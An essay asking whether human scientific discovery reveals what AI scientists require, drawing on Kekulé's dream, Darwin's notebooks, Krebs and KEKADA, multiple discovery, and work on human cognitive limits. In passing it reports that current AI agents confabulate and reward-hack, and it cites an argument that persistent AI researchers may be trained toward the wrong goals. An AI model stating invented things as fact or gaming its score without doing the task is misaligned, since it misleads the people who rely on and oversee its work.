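# Does human scientific discovery show what AI science requires?

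## The inference from human discovery to AI science

AI science is research in which artificial intelligence systems do some or all of the work of proposing hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and revising beliefs in light of the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the field to DENDRAL, a 1960s Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. King's robot Adam, which studied yeast genes, chose experiments, performed them with laboratory robotics and updated the probabilities of its hypotheses. King considers it the first machine to discover something new this way. In 2024, half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

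Nearly all the discoveries on record are still human ones, so people who want to know what a fully artificial researcher would need tend to start from how humans have done it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, are a clear case. They hold that the step from AI tools to machines that do science on their own requires understanding how the best scientists work: why they are curious, what makes them creative, how they come to understand things. Recreating these traits artificially is, in their view, "essential to the success of autonomous science", even if some of the traits turn out to be beyond copying. With curiosity as the example, the reasoning goes like this:

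1. Human scientists made their discoveries by being curious.
2. Discovery needs curiosity.
3. So an AI that makes discoveries will be curious.

Other people make the same argument with something else in place of curiosity, such as intuition, specialisation, membership of a community or long-range goals. They reason that humans made discoveries through X and that discovery needs X, so an AI that makes discoveries will have X.

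### The middle step

Hardly anyone disputes that human discoverers were curious. If discovery requires curiosity, then any discoverer, including an AI, must be curious, and this follows regardless of what past scientists were like. The history matters only as evidence that discovery does require curiosity, and it is odd evidence because every case comes from a single species.

"Discovery needs X" also has two readings. X may be a *requirement*, something any successful researcher, human or machine, must have because of the problem being solved. Or X may be a response to a *human limit*, a bound on people's memory, lifespan, computation or communication that a machine may not share. On the second reading, the claim is true only of people, so nothing follows about AI.

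Krenn and Champion's essay has material for both readings. One example is curiosity, which AI researchers use to mean a reward that an agent earns by taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Krenn and Champion report that agents with this reward learned to play many computer games without relying on the score. The reward is useful because some games give almost no feedback until the end, which is a fact about the games. This gives some reason to think that the problem itself calls for the *function* of curiosity, meaning what it achieves. It doesn't show that the problem also calls for the *form* of curiosity, the particular way humans achieve it, since there is no need to suppose that the game-playing agents felt anything. Krenn and Champion want criteria that would apply equally to people and machines, so they are already looking for functions.

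They write that some scientists are motivated by knowing that life is short, and they ask whether "artificial finiteness" might motivate machines too. This may well be true of human scientists, but it is hard to believe that AI science requires finiteness, because the shortness of life is so clearly a human limit.

Human limits only partly explain the preference for simple models. Krenn and Champion attribute it to people's limited memory and computing speed, and suggest that a system with different resources could build models beyond human reach. Krenn's work with two physicists provides some evidence. They used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, which hundreds of researchers had been refining for twenty to thirty years. The program found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive. After half a year of analysis, the team could confirm the designs by calculation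 but could not explain the underlying idea. A search can evidently find a better instrument without anyone understanding why it is better, although people had chosen what to look for. But machines also have finite computing power, so a model that saves calculation is useful to any researcher whose computing power is limited, human or machine.

*Free the PhD*, an essay by the life scientist pracheeac, applies the human-limit reading to almost everything in science. It argues that doctoral programmes, journals, peer review and even the scientific method are workarounds for people reading slowly, holding little in working memory and judging their own results badly. It concludes that AI laboratories that copy human scientists are importing constraints their machines do not have. This is a useful corrective, but it goes too far. Replication, for instance, guards against error, and machines make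 errors too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists confabulation (stating invented things as fact) and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task) among the failings of current AI agents, so checks on researchers' errors still have a purpose when the researcher is a program.

The conclusion can also come true even when the argument for it is bad, because engineers may build AI scientists to imitate human ones. *Free the PhD* describes laboratories that do this by taking what human scientists do and speeding it up. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) recounts an earlier example. Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and their collaborators took scientific thinking to be ordinary problem solving applied to harder problems, wrote programs that emulated human problem solvers, and used them to model historical discoveries such as that of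 oxygen. A system designed to work as people do will share their practices whether or not discovery needs them. Finding a practice in a successful AI scientist therefore does not show that the practice is required, though a successful AI scientist without it would show that it is not required, at least for that kind of problem.

### Why the inference matters

People use this reasoning to support two different predictions. One is that AI science will need goal-directed planning, which means choosing actions by predicting their outcomes and comparing them with a goal. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity has solved big scientific problems through tenacious individuals and institutions, and that a mind without some tenacity of its own is unlikely to match that output. According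 to the page, this tenacity need not take a human form, since the chess computer Deep Blue won without any passion for chess, and simple drug discoveries might be enough for a disease like Alzheimer's. But if the argument holds for the hardest problems, the AI systems that solve them will also persist when they meet obstacles, and the page adds that training is liable to give them the wrong goals.

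The other prediction is that AI science will always need human partners. An essay in Social Science Space (2026) argues that science, as a source of authoritative knowledge, "fundamentally depends on human life", including shared goals and experiences, and that full automation would produce a caricature of it. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automating the Practice of Science* that people should keep monitoring whether research serves society, because which questions are worth answering depends on society's changing needs. This claim about what should happen would hold even if a machine could do every step alone. King lists things at which human scientists remain better, including tacit experimental understanding and telling important questions from merely tractable ones. These are advantages over the machines of 2026 and may not last, so they don't show that AI science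 requires humans.

### Basic terms

A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue text one *token* at a time. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Further training turns the model into a system that answers questions and solves problems. The *context window* is the number of tokens the model can process at once. An *agent* is an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as running code or messaging other agents, to complete a task.

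Much of the discussion treats research as a search. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all candidate answers that the search could in principle consider, such as every molecule that might make a drug or every chain of logical steps that might make a proof. A *prior* is the weight a searcher gives each candidate before seeing new evidence. A chemist who begins with molecules similar to a known drug is acting on a prior. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks a candidate, such as a proof checker, a program test or an experiment.

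Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote a version in Lean in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematics was largely known, and Claude contributed a version whose individual steps don't need a human referee.

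### Human limits and AI resources

Measurements of a human limit help show whether a machine shares it. Working memory is the material a person can keep in mind while thinking. Psychologists measure it in *chunks*, which are familiar patterns stored in memory and recognised as one unit. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan stopped participants from silently repeating the words they had to remember. Participants then recalled the same number of chunks whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pools 190 studies with 18,573 participants to estimate reading speed, and *A Lingering Question Addressed* gives the fastest speech that listeners can still follow well.

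*Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) followed the careers of 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who began publishing in 2000, and a summary from Adam Mickiewicz University reports how many had stopped publishing and when. The study treats scientists who stop publishing as having left science, so it will count some people as having left who kept doing research inside companies. The time needed to train a researcher comes from *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a US government table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

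Most of the AI figures are for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked first of 74 models in Artificial Analysis' independent *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Its tasks cost $26.54 and took 44.1 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour for one copy. The figures for large numbers of workers come from two sources. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 agents to work on Fermat's Last Theorem again, this time without a researcher directing them. The agents started with a list of milestones and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier effort, and had a proof in 28.7 hours. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many human-equivalent workers one company's chips could run, a calculation their institute, Epoch AI, calls speculative.

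| | Human researcher | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Material in view at once | About 3 chunks without rehearsal (*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*) | 1 million tokens, or about 1,500 pages (Artificial Analysis) |
| Reading | 238 words a minute for non-fiction (Brysbaert) | $8 to take in 1 million tokens (Artificial Analysis), which a person would need about 53 hours to read |
| Length of career | Half stop publishing within 10 years, two-thirds within 20 (Adam Mickiewicz University) | No fatigue (King); the developer decides when to retire a model |
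| One more trained expert | 6.8 years from starting graduate school to a science or engineering doctorate, US median (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics) | No new training; about $36 an hour to run another copy (from Artificial Analysis) |
| Workers in parallel | 58,131 new US research doctorates in 2024, all fields (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics) | 1,000 agents on one proof (Martin and colleagues); perhaps tens of millions on a narrow set of tasks (Denain and colleagues) |
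| Communication | Listeners follow up to about 275 words a minute (*A Lingering Question Addressed*) | One copy writes 103 tokens a second, about 4,600 words a minute (Artificial Analysis) |

The comparison of memory somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. A context window is more like a desk covered with open papers than like working memory, and human researchers can consult open papers too. A single chunk in an expert's memory can also stand for a great deal of stored knowledge. The difference in copying is harder to dismiss. A university that wants a second specialist in a narrow area of chemistry must wait years, while a company with one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Such parallel work already happens at OpenAI, where, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*, users at the 99th percentile were regularly starting more than 60 hours of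 agent work a day by June 2026.

### Limits that AI systems have of their own

Research projects can outgrow a context window of a million tokens. Even at one token a line, the first Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have filled thirteen of them. Martin and colleagues report that Claude's early attempts at the proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A shared graph solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so that any agent could look up which ones still needed proof. Humans may break problems into parts and keep written records because their memory is limited, but machines also have limited memory, even if it is larger.

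AI systems are worse than people at learning from experience. A human researcher learns from each day's work, but the built-in knowledge of a language model in ordinary use stops at a cutoff date. Documentation from the software company Box gives this date as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which it lists as released that July. A model has to write down anything it learns after its cutoff and read it again later. Such notes help to a degree, though they contain only what the model chose to record. When Anthropic let Claude Fable 5 keep files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, its performance improved three times as much as an earlier model's had with the same help.

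Another drawback of copies is that a thousand agents running one model start with much the same prior, so a promising lead that the model undervalues is likely to go untried by all of them. There is little direct evidence on this. Anthropic warns, in its work on multiagent systems, that harmless quirks in single agents might compound across many. Krenn and Champion worry that hidden biases in the design of artificial scientists would create blind spots, regions of the search that go unexplored. Human researchers have some protection against this because they have different teachers and rivalries.

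Faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as the growth of yeast. Musslick and colleagues call data collection a significant bottleneck in discovery, and point out that physical tasks such as invasive brain recordings can be harder to automate than intellectual ones. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes, for example, that the drugs that clinical trials will bring to approval by 2030 are already in development. It forecasts that physical research will advance proportionally less than digital research over the same period. If human scientists have a habit because experiments are slow and expensive, such as thinking hard about which one to run next, an AI scientist facing the same experiments has the same reason to adopt it.

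## What the records of human discovery can show

The inference from human discovery to AI science starts with a historical claim that people made their discoveries through curiosity, intuition or some other means. Some of these claims are easy to check, since anyone can see that chemists specialise. Claims about what went on in a scientist's head are much harder to check, and many of the favourite examples are of this kind.

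Dated laboratory notebooks are the best evidence, because the scientist wrote the entries before knowing how things would turn out. Letters come next. They can be just as early, but the writer may want to impress the recipient or keep a secret. In memoirs and anniversary speeches, scientists recall events from decades earlier, already knowing which of their ideas succeeded. Interviews are of limited help, because the historian Holmes found in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography* that scientists tend to repeat what they have already written. Computer reconstructions test whether the steps that a historian has pieced together would lead to the discovery, so they depend on the records the historian used.

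### Kekulé's dream

In 1890 chemists gathered in Berlin to celebrate August Kekulé's theory of benzene, a compound of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms. Kekulé told them that he had once dozed off by the fire in Ghent and seen chains of atoms twisting like snakes, one of which seized its own tail. He woke up and spent the rest of the night working out what would follow if benzene were a ring.

In *It Began with a Daydream*, the historian Rocke compares this story with the dated evidence. If the daydream happened as Kekulé described it, it was probably early in 1862, when a ring would have been a bad theory. Chemists could not see molecules, so they counted isomers, which are different compounds made of the same atoms. In 1861 and 1862 they thought that benzene itself had two isomers, but a ring with six equivalent positions allows only one form of benzene. Such a ring also allows only one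 product when another atom or group replaces one hydrogen, and three when two hydrogens are replaced, since the second replacement can be next to the first, one place further along, or opposite. In 1863 and 1864 several chemists showed that the extra isomers were errors, and the counts began to match the one, one and three that a ring allows. Kekulé recalled that his draft lay among his papers for nearly a year before he published in January 1865, which would date the draft to early 1864, when this evidence was coming in.

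The closest thing to a contemporary account is a letter Kekulé wrote to his friend Adolf Baeyer on 11 January 1865. Kekulé had been depressed since his wife's death, and he told Baeyer that in his clearer spells he had "dreamed a lot and sometimes even concocted theories". He was about to send a paper to Paris, but he warned that its good parts were not new and its new parts were not good. He didn't mention a snake, and by "dreamed" he may only have meant idle thinking.

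Some scholars think that Kekulé made the story up. One has called him a fraud who wanted to take credit from rivals such as Joseph Loschmidt, an Austrian schoolteacher who drew the core of benzene as a circle in 1861. Rocke trusts him, partly because nobody had contested his priority by 1890, so he had no rival claims to defeat. Kekulé also told his audience that dreaming was not enough. These are decent reasons to think he was sincere, but as Rocke grants, he could still have misremembered. Tansjö (1993), in *The Fictitious Kekulé-dream*, suspects a misunderstanding, in which "Schlange", the German for snake, was only a figure of speech for a twisting chain. Kekulé's son remembered his father talking about a vision of the ring forming, and his account doesn't mention a snake.

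Who is right matters less for the inference to AI than one might expect. Rocke notes that a chemist could draw more than 200 structures with benzene's formula. If the dream supplied the ring, it supplied one of these candidates, and Kekulé still needed the isomer counts to argue for it. In 1861, Loschmidt had declined to choose a structure because chemists knew too little.

### Darwin's autobiography and notebooks

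Charles Darwin left both a memoir and notebooks covering the same months. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), most of which he wrote in 1876, Darwin recalled opening his first notebook on the origin of species in July 1837 and collecting facts "without any theory". In October 1838, he recalled, he happened to read Thomas Malthus's essay on population for amusement. It struck him at once that favourable variations would survive in a struggle for existence, which gave him a theory to work with.

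Darwin's notebooks, transcribed in *Early writings of Charles Darwin* (Barrett, 1974), are full of theories from the start. Darwin first supposed that new species arise suddenly from old ones. Later he worked on a theory about reproduction, which he abandoned after reading Malthus in September 1838, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. A review titled *Howard E. Gruber, Darwin on man* describes how the psychologist Howard Gruber used the notebooks to trace how Darwin gradually assembled the theory of natural selection. Gruber found false starts and slow progress as well as moments of insight. Reading Malthus was one of these moments, but it organised ideas that Darwin had been preparing for more than a year. His choice of Malthus was also less accidental than he remembered, because his interest in human behaviour had already taken him well outside natural history.

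Darwin was right in his memoir that Malthus mattered. He misremembered the month he read Malthus, which is harmless, but his claim to have worked without a theory is a serious error for anyone arguing from his habits. A reader who trusted it might conclude that an artificial researcher should gather facts without hypotheses and wait for an insight, but Darwin didn't work that way.

### Rebuilding Krebs's path to the urea cycle

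In 1932 the biochemist Hans Krebs and his assistant Kurt Henseleit discovered the cycle by which mammals make urea to dispose of ammonia. Ornithine combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to form citrulline, which takes up more ammonia and becomes arginine. Arginine then reacts with water to give urea and ornithine. Because the ornithine can be reused, a little of it can lead to a lot of urea. Both men's notebooks survive complete, so historians can follow the work closely.

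*Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes KEKADA, a program the pair had introduced in 1988 to model how Krebs worked. Before each experiment, KEKADA sets an expectation, such as that ornithine and ammonia in liver slices will produce urea at a rate between 2 and 10 units. If the rate is 20, the program treats the result as a surprise, stops its current task and generates hypotheses about the result. It then proposes experiments, such as changing the apparatus to make the effect larger, testing related substances, or leaving out one ingredient at a time.

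KEKADA rediscovered the urea cycle and a reaction that Krebs found in 1933. Kulkarni and Simon describe the second rediscovery in detail. It began with the surprising result that ornithine produced ammonia in kidney tissue. KEKADA tried other amino acids, found that they did the same, and identified the type of reaction. Then glutamic acid gave less of one product than expected. Adding arsenite, which blocks certain reactions, should not have changed the amount of ammonia, but it increased it. KEKADA eventually hypothesized that something was using up the ammonia, combined ammonia with glutamic acid, and got glutamine.

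KEKADA had a lot of help. Its makers supplied the first surprise, the background chemistry and three reaction pathways that chemists had already proposed, and a user typed in the result of every experiment. Of its 43 heuristics, or rules of thumb, 28 were general and 15 were specific to particular fields. One of its rules for proposing experiments applied only to the metabolic biochemistry of the early 1900s. The program did not choose to study urea, and it described experiments too abstractly to be carried out without added details. Kulkarni and Simon concede that scientists also use other heuristics and that the program would not make a good experimental scientist.

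They also report that KEKADA's behaviour matches Krebs's well. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they took the program's strategies from records of how scientists had behaved. Its success on other problems, including the structure of alcohol and the production of electric current by magnetism, is better evidence that the strategies are general. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Urea cycle* describes a later simulation that drew on newly edited notebooks and was part of a study that also examined instruments and the correction of mistakes. If two programs with different rules both arrive at the urea cycle, at most one can match Krebs's work in every detail.

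### Can people report how they had an idea?

Darwin may have forgotten what he once knew, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) suggests that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes at all. It discusses an experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Yet fewer than a third mentioned the hint when explaining how they found it, even when he pressed them. One participant, a psychology professor, reported that the solution had arrived together with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this position give whatever cause seems plausible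 to them.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of verbal reports depends on what people report and when. They considered thinking aloud during a task useful data because people are reporting what they are attending to. Explaining afterwards where an idea came from requires memory and often guesswork. Neither side gives much reason to rely on a speech made 28 years after the daydream it describes, though they disagree about verbal reports in general. A notebook is closer to thinking aloud, but its author still chooses what to write down.

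Even Simon, who studied discovery professionally, had trouble recalling how he made one of his own discoveries. In 1954 he had explained why the second most common word in a book occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. When he tried to reconstruct the work in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he remembered searching a table of integrals and picturing a book growing word by word, but his memory of the main steps was sketchy and he had "no scraps of paper" to check it against.

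### Which discoveries leave a record

Even if every surviving story were accurate, the stories would be a biased sample, because failures leave few records. Kekulé was unusual in mentioning some of his own. According to Tansjö's account of the speech, Kekulé had often seen atoms dancing before his eyes, but nothing of scientific value came of it until a bus ride in London in the mid-1850s. Other chemists may have daydreamed just as vividly and discovered nothing. If nine in ten great chemists daydreamed about molecules, we would learn very little from this unless we knew that the figure was lower for forgotten chemists. Notebooks preserve some failures of successful people, such as Darwin's abandoned theories, but archives have less reason to keep the papers of people who never succeeded.

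Fame distorts the sample further, because people like to retell dramatic stories. Many people have heard of Kekulé's snake, and of the mathematical insight that came to Henri Poincaré as he stepped onto a bus. Far fewer have heard of the 1864 paper on isomers by Bernhard Tollens and Rudolf Fittig, although Rocke thinks it finally spurred Kekulé to act. Anyone who argues from the famous cases will tend to overrate sudden insight and underrate routine checking.

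Historians can correct for some of this by studying failures and obscure scientists. But all the discoverers in these archives were human. They all slept, aged and forgot things, so historians could not learn from more such cases whether discovery requires any of that.

### Multiple discovery

Different people have often reached the same result independently, and such cases can help show how much any one person's thinking mattered. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on a single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, examined 264 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 85 had three or more. He proposed that all discoveries are in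 principle multiples, so the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists made them again without knowing of his work.

*Classics in Historiography of Science* concludes from this argument that individual genius cannot explain discoveries. That goes too far, since two geniuses can make the same discovery, and a gifted person may make it decades before anyone else would have. Multiples do show that a discovery doesn't require any trait that one of its discoverers lacked. Alfred Russel Wallace thought of natural selection in 1858 during a fever in the Malay Archipelago, while Darwin had reached it in London with the help of his notebooks, so the discovery required neither the fever nor those notebooks. But both men had read Malthus and travelled as naturalists, and both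 were human. Comparing them can rule out personal quirks as requirements, but not traits that all people share, and the inference to AI is mostly about those shared traits.

The number of multiple discoveries also depends on how similar two findings must be to count as the same discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the light bulb as a standard example, with Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin as its claimed inventors, but their lamps were not identical. Benzene counts as a multiple if any ring-like drawing is enough, because Loschmidt made one before Kekulé. If the discovery was a particular ring supported by an argument from evidence, Kekulé was the only discoverer on Rocke's account. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports critics' complaints that some cases fit the label better than others and that the idea leaves one-time discoveries unexplained. Merton's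 explanation for one-time discoveries was that publication often stops other people from finishing the same work. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples very hard to refute. A list of 148 or 264 cases can't settle that claim either, because nobody knows how many discoveries there were in total.

### Sufficient routes

The philosopher Joseph Pitt doubts that historical cases can support any general claims about science. If philosophers choose a case because it fits their thesis, they haven't tested the thesis, and if they start from the case, they can't generalise from one example. Burian (2022), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, answers that good case studies reveal ways of working that the standard philosophical accounts miss, such as exploratory experiments. Pitt's worry is serious for claims about what all discovery needs, but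 much less so for claims about what can work, because a single well-documented success shows that a method can work.

Simon made only the weaker claim that the discovery programs contained processes "sufficient" for the discoveries, given much the same starting point as the human scientists, and so offered a possible explanation of how those scientists succeeded. The starting point matters a great deal. Kekulé's ring convinced most German chemists after 1865, but in 1862 it would have contradicted the accepted facts, regardless of how he had arrived at it.

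The evidence from Krebs supports a similar claim, that following up surprises was enough to find the urea cycle, given slices of living tissue and the chemistry of 1932. A chemist who ignored surprises, or a machine that tested every amino acid in turn, might also have found it. Whether they would have depends on how many substances there were to test and how long each test took, and nobody can learn the answer by studying how Krebs did it.

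## Three tests for telling a requirement from a human limit

Whether another researcher would have had to follow up surprises, as Krebs did, depends on the problem and on what other researchers, including machines, could do instead. Three tests help to work it out for any feature of human discovery:

1. *The problem test.* Does the feature follow from the problem alone, for any searcher with finite resources?
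2. *The limit test.* Does it follow from a limit on people's time, memory, computation or communication?
3. *The machine test.* When a machine doesn't have that limit, does the feature persist, change form or vanish?

A feature can pass both the problem test and the limit test. Note-taking does, since a machine's memory can run out just as a person's can. Finding a human limit behind a feature is therefore grounds for dismissing it only if the feature also fails the problem test.

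### Deriving a feature from the problem

It is fairly easy to show that a feature helps, but much harder to show that nothing could succeed without it. Earlier work had shown that an agent can act optimally by using a world model, meaning internal predictions of what its actions will lead to. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent that does well on a certain family of tasks must have one.

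The proof treats the tasks as bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. Before pressing it 100 times, the robot must bet on whether the door will open more than *k* times or at most *k* times. One bet reveals little, but a robot that bets well for every *k* from 0 to 100 must switch from "more" to "at most" near the true rate. A robot that switches at 30 is acting on a probability of about 30%, however its makers built it.

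Nayebi's theorem also covers agents that make mistakes and choose partly at random. The error in the probabilities recovered from an agent's bets has two main parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of presses. The other is proportional to the agent's average regret, the share of the best possible success rate that it fails to achieve.

The proof holds whether the agent is a person or a program, as the problem test requires. But the result depends heavily on the tasks. If the bets are about a single press, the agent doesn't need an accurate model, and Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. Science is not a precisely defined family of tasks, so for most features of discovery the problem test has to be a less formal argument.

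The condition about finite resources also matters, because a searcher with unlimited computation could try every candidate and would hardly need any of the habits of human scientists. All real machines have limited computation, so a feature that every finite searcher needs counts as a requirement.

### Deriving a feature from a human limit

The limit test has a method of its own, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020) set out in *Resource-rational analysis*. The idea is to work out how people would think if they made the best use of limited minds. The researcher starts by stating the problem that people are solving, then lists the mental operations they might use and what each one costs. The next step is to find the strategy that maximises

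expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking,

where the cost includes time and effort that the person could have spent on something else. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

One of Lieder and Griffiths's examples is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who is offered seven gambles and wants to win at least $5 may choose the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five. Suppose that looking at another gamble would raise the expected winnings by 20 cents but take effort worth 30 cents. Stopping is then the right choice, but it would be the wrong one for a computer that can inspect a gamble for a fraction of a cent. The derivation thus predicts that the machine test should find no satisficing when looking at more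 options takes almost no effort.

Explanations from a human limit are easy to invent afterwards. Lieder and Griffiths point out that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, and their method lets researchers keep adjusting how much time and effort they assume thinking takes. They present it as a method rather than a finished theory, and write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are". In some experiments people even err in the unexpected direction, gathering more evidence than the best strategy calls for when they judge which way most of the dots on a screen are moving. An explanation from a human limit is more convincing when someone has measured the limit separately, as psychologists have done for working memory.

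### Griffiths's three limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) applies this reasoning to human intelligence as a whole. He begins with three human limits that machines need not share.

The first limit is time. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience. People therefore have to learn from little data, and since many conclusions fit that data, they need to lean towards the right ones from the start. Griffiths defines an *inductive bias* as anything other than the data that influences a learner's conclusion, and a prior is one way of expressing it. Machines can often learn from more data instead. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat one of the world's best players, had many human lifetimes of simulated play. GPT-3, a language model from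 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which would take thousands of years to say aloud.

People also have limited computation, because one brain has to handle everything, so they break problems into parts and set subgoals. The fastest human solvers of Rubik's cube memorise dozens or hundreds of sequences of moves, work through intermediate stages such as completing one side, and finish in about 50 moves. Computer calculations have shown that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. Similarly, Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they couldn't identify any goal behind them. Griffiths concludes that subgoals are "not a necessary part of intelligence", since a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the end.

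Finally, people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. For problems too large for one brain or one lifetime, they rely on language, teaching, writing, the division of labour, and institutions such as scientific journals. These allow knowledge to accumulate over generations, which Griffiths calls cumulative cultural evolution. A machine can pass on what it has learned by copying it directly. The three limits also make one another worse. A short life leaves less time for computation, and slow communication makes it harder to draw on other people's brains.

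This is a persuasive account of why people have these features, but it doesn't follow that machines will do without them. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people where both face the same limits, as in particle physics and cosmology, where data are scarce for everyone. His claim about subgoals is true of a system with enough computation, but for many research problems no machine has enough. Claude's agents, for instance, managed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only with the help of a graph of smaller statements. Subgoals may therefore reflect a human limit in solving a Rubik's cube but be required for a very long proof.

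### Marr's levels of analysis

A machine may keep a feature in a form that is hard to recognise, so the machine test needs a way to decide what counts as the same feature. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The *computational level* covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic level* covers how the system represents information and the steps it uses to transform it. The *implementation level* covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A child adding on paper, a shopkeeper using an abacus, and a pocket calculator all solve the same problem with different steps and materials.

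The function of a feature belongs to the computational level, and its form to the other two. Most of the human record concerns form. Krebs's work, for example, suggests leaving out one ingredient at a time. The function is to find out which ingredients matter, which anyone who wants to explain a reaction has to do somehow. Testing them one at a time is the form, and a robot that could run 500 experiments at once might do better to vary many ingredients together.

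Neuroscientists have debated whether to work out what problem a system solves before or after studying its mechanism, according to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024). For judging AI science, it makes sense to start with the problem, because the mechanism is most likely to differ between humans and AI. The problem should be described specifically enough that some conceivable researcher would fail to meet the description. Describing the function of Kekulé's daydream as "producing an idea" makes the claim empty, because every researcher needs to do that, while "picturing a snake" is too specific, because no researcher needs to.

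### Do hard problems force researchers to be alike?

The difficulty of scientific problems may be the best reason to expect AI scientists to resemble human ones. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, and the more alike any two systems that can do it are likely to be. They call this the *contravariance principle*. They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. For example, many neural networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real-world photographs into a thousand categories.

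Their main evidence comes from vision. Researchers trained artificial neural networks to recognise objects in photographs, without using any brain data. The networks' inner layers still predicted the activity of neurons in several visual areas of monkeys' brains, and did so better than untrained networks did. Evolution and engineering seem to have reached similar solutions. If science is like vision in this respect, the habits that successful human scientists share may be ones that any successful scientist would need.

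Cao and Yamins make a weaker claim. They call the principle a tautology and describe their way of applying it as a heuristic, and they expect similarity only in the respects that matter for the task. They also expect systems with different resources to find different solutions, and AI systems have very different resources from people. Finally, they allow that several solutions may exist even though only one arose, through an accident of history. Human science could easily be such a case, because it arose in only one species.

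The logic also has a gap, because a smaller set of solutions is not always more uniform. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) raises this objection about movement, arguing that a few very different solutions leave more variety than many nearly identical ones. For example, few aircraft can cross the Atlantic, but both balloons and jets have done it.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, close part of this gap with a proof about neural networks. Suppose two networks already agree closely in two neighbouring layers, in the sense that a linear formula converts the activity of one into that of the other. The theorem then guarantees that individual units match as well, at least in the proportion

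*m* / *d*,

where *m* is the smallest number of units in the earlier layer that the task requires and *d* is the number that one network has there. If a task needs 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of them have counterparts in the other network. If the layer has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 8%. A further theorem says that for networks with nothing redundant, agreement in the last layer almost always forces agreement in the earlier ones.

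These theorems make the principle more credible, but they also show that it depends heavily on having little spare capacity. A researcher with a lot of spare memory and computation has more freedom to work differently. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that real networks use much of their capacity, but leave measuring this to future work. They also cite experiments in which harder tasks made networks' activity (Marr's algorithmic level) more alike but their connection weights (his implementation level) more different.

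Systems can also be alike for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals, with a cue showing which one to count. All 40 found essentially the same solution. They then trained new networks with a penalty for resembling an earlier one, and these solved the task differently, using oscillating activity. Across the tasks studied, such alternatives sometimes did better under difficult or unfamiliar conditions. The first 40 networks had matched because the training method favours simple solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that ordinary training alone produced structurally different solutions to one task.

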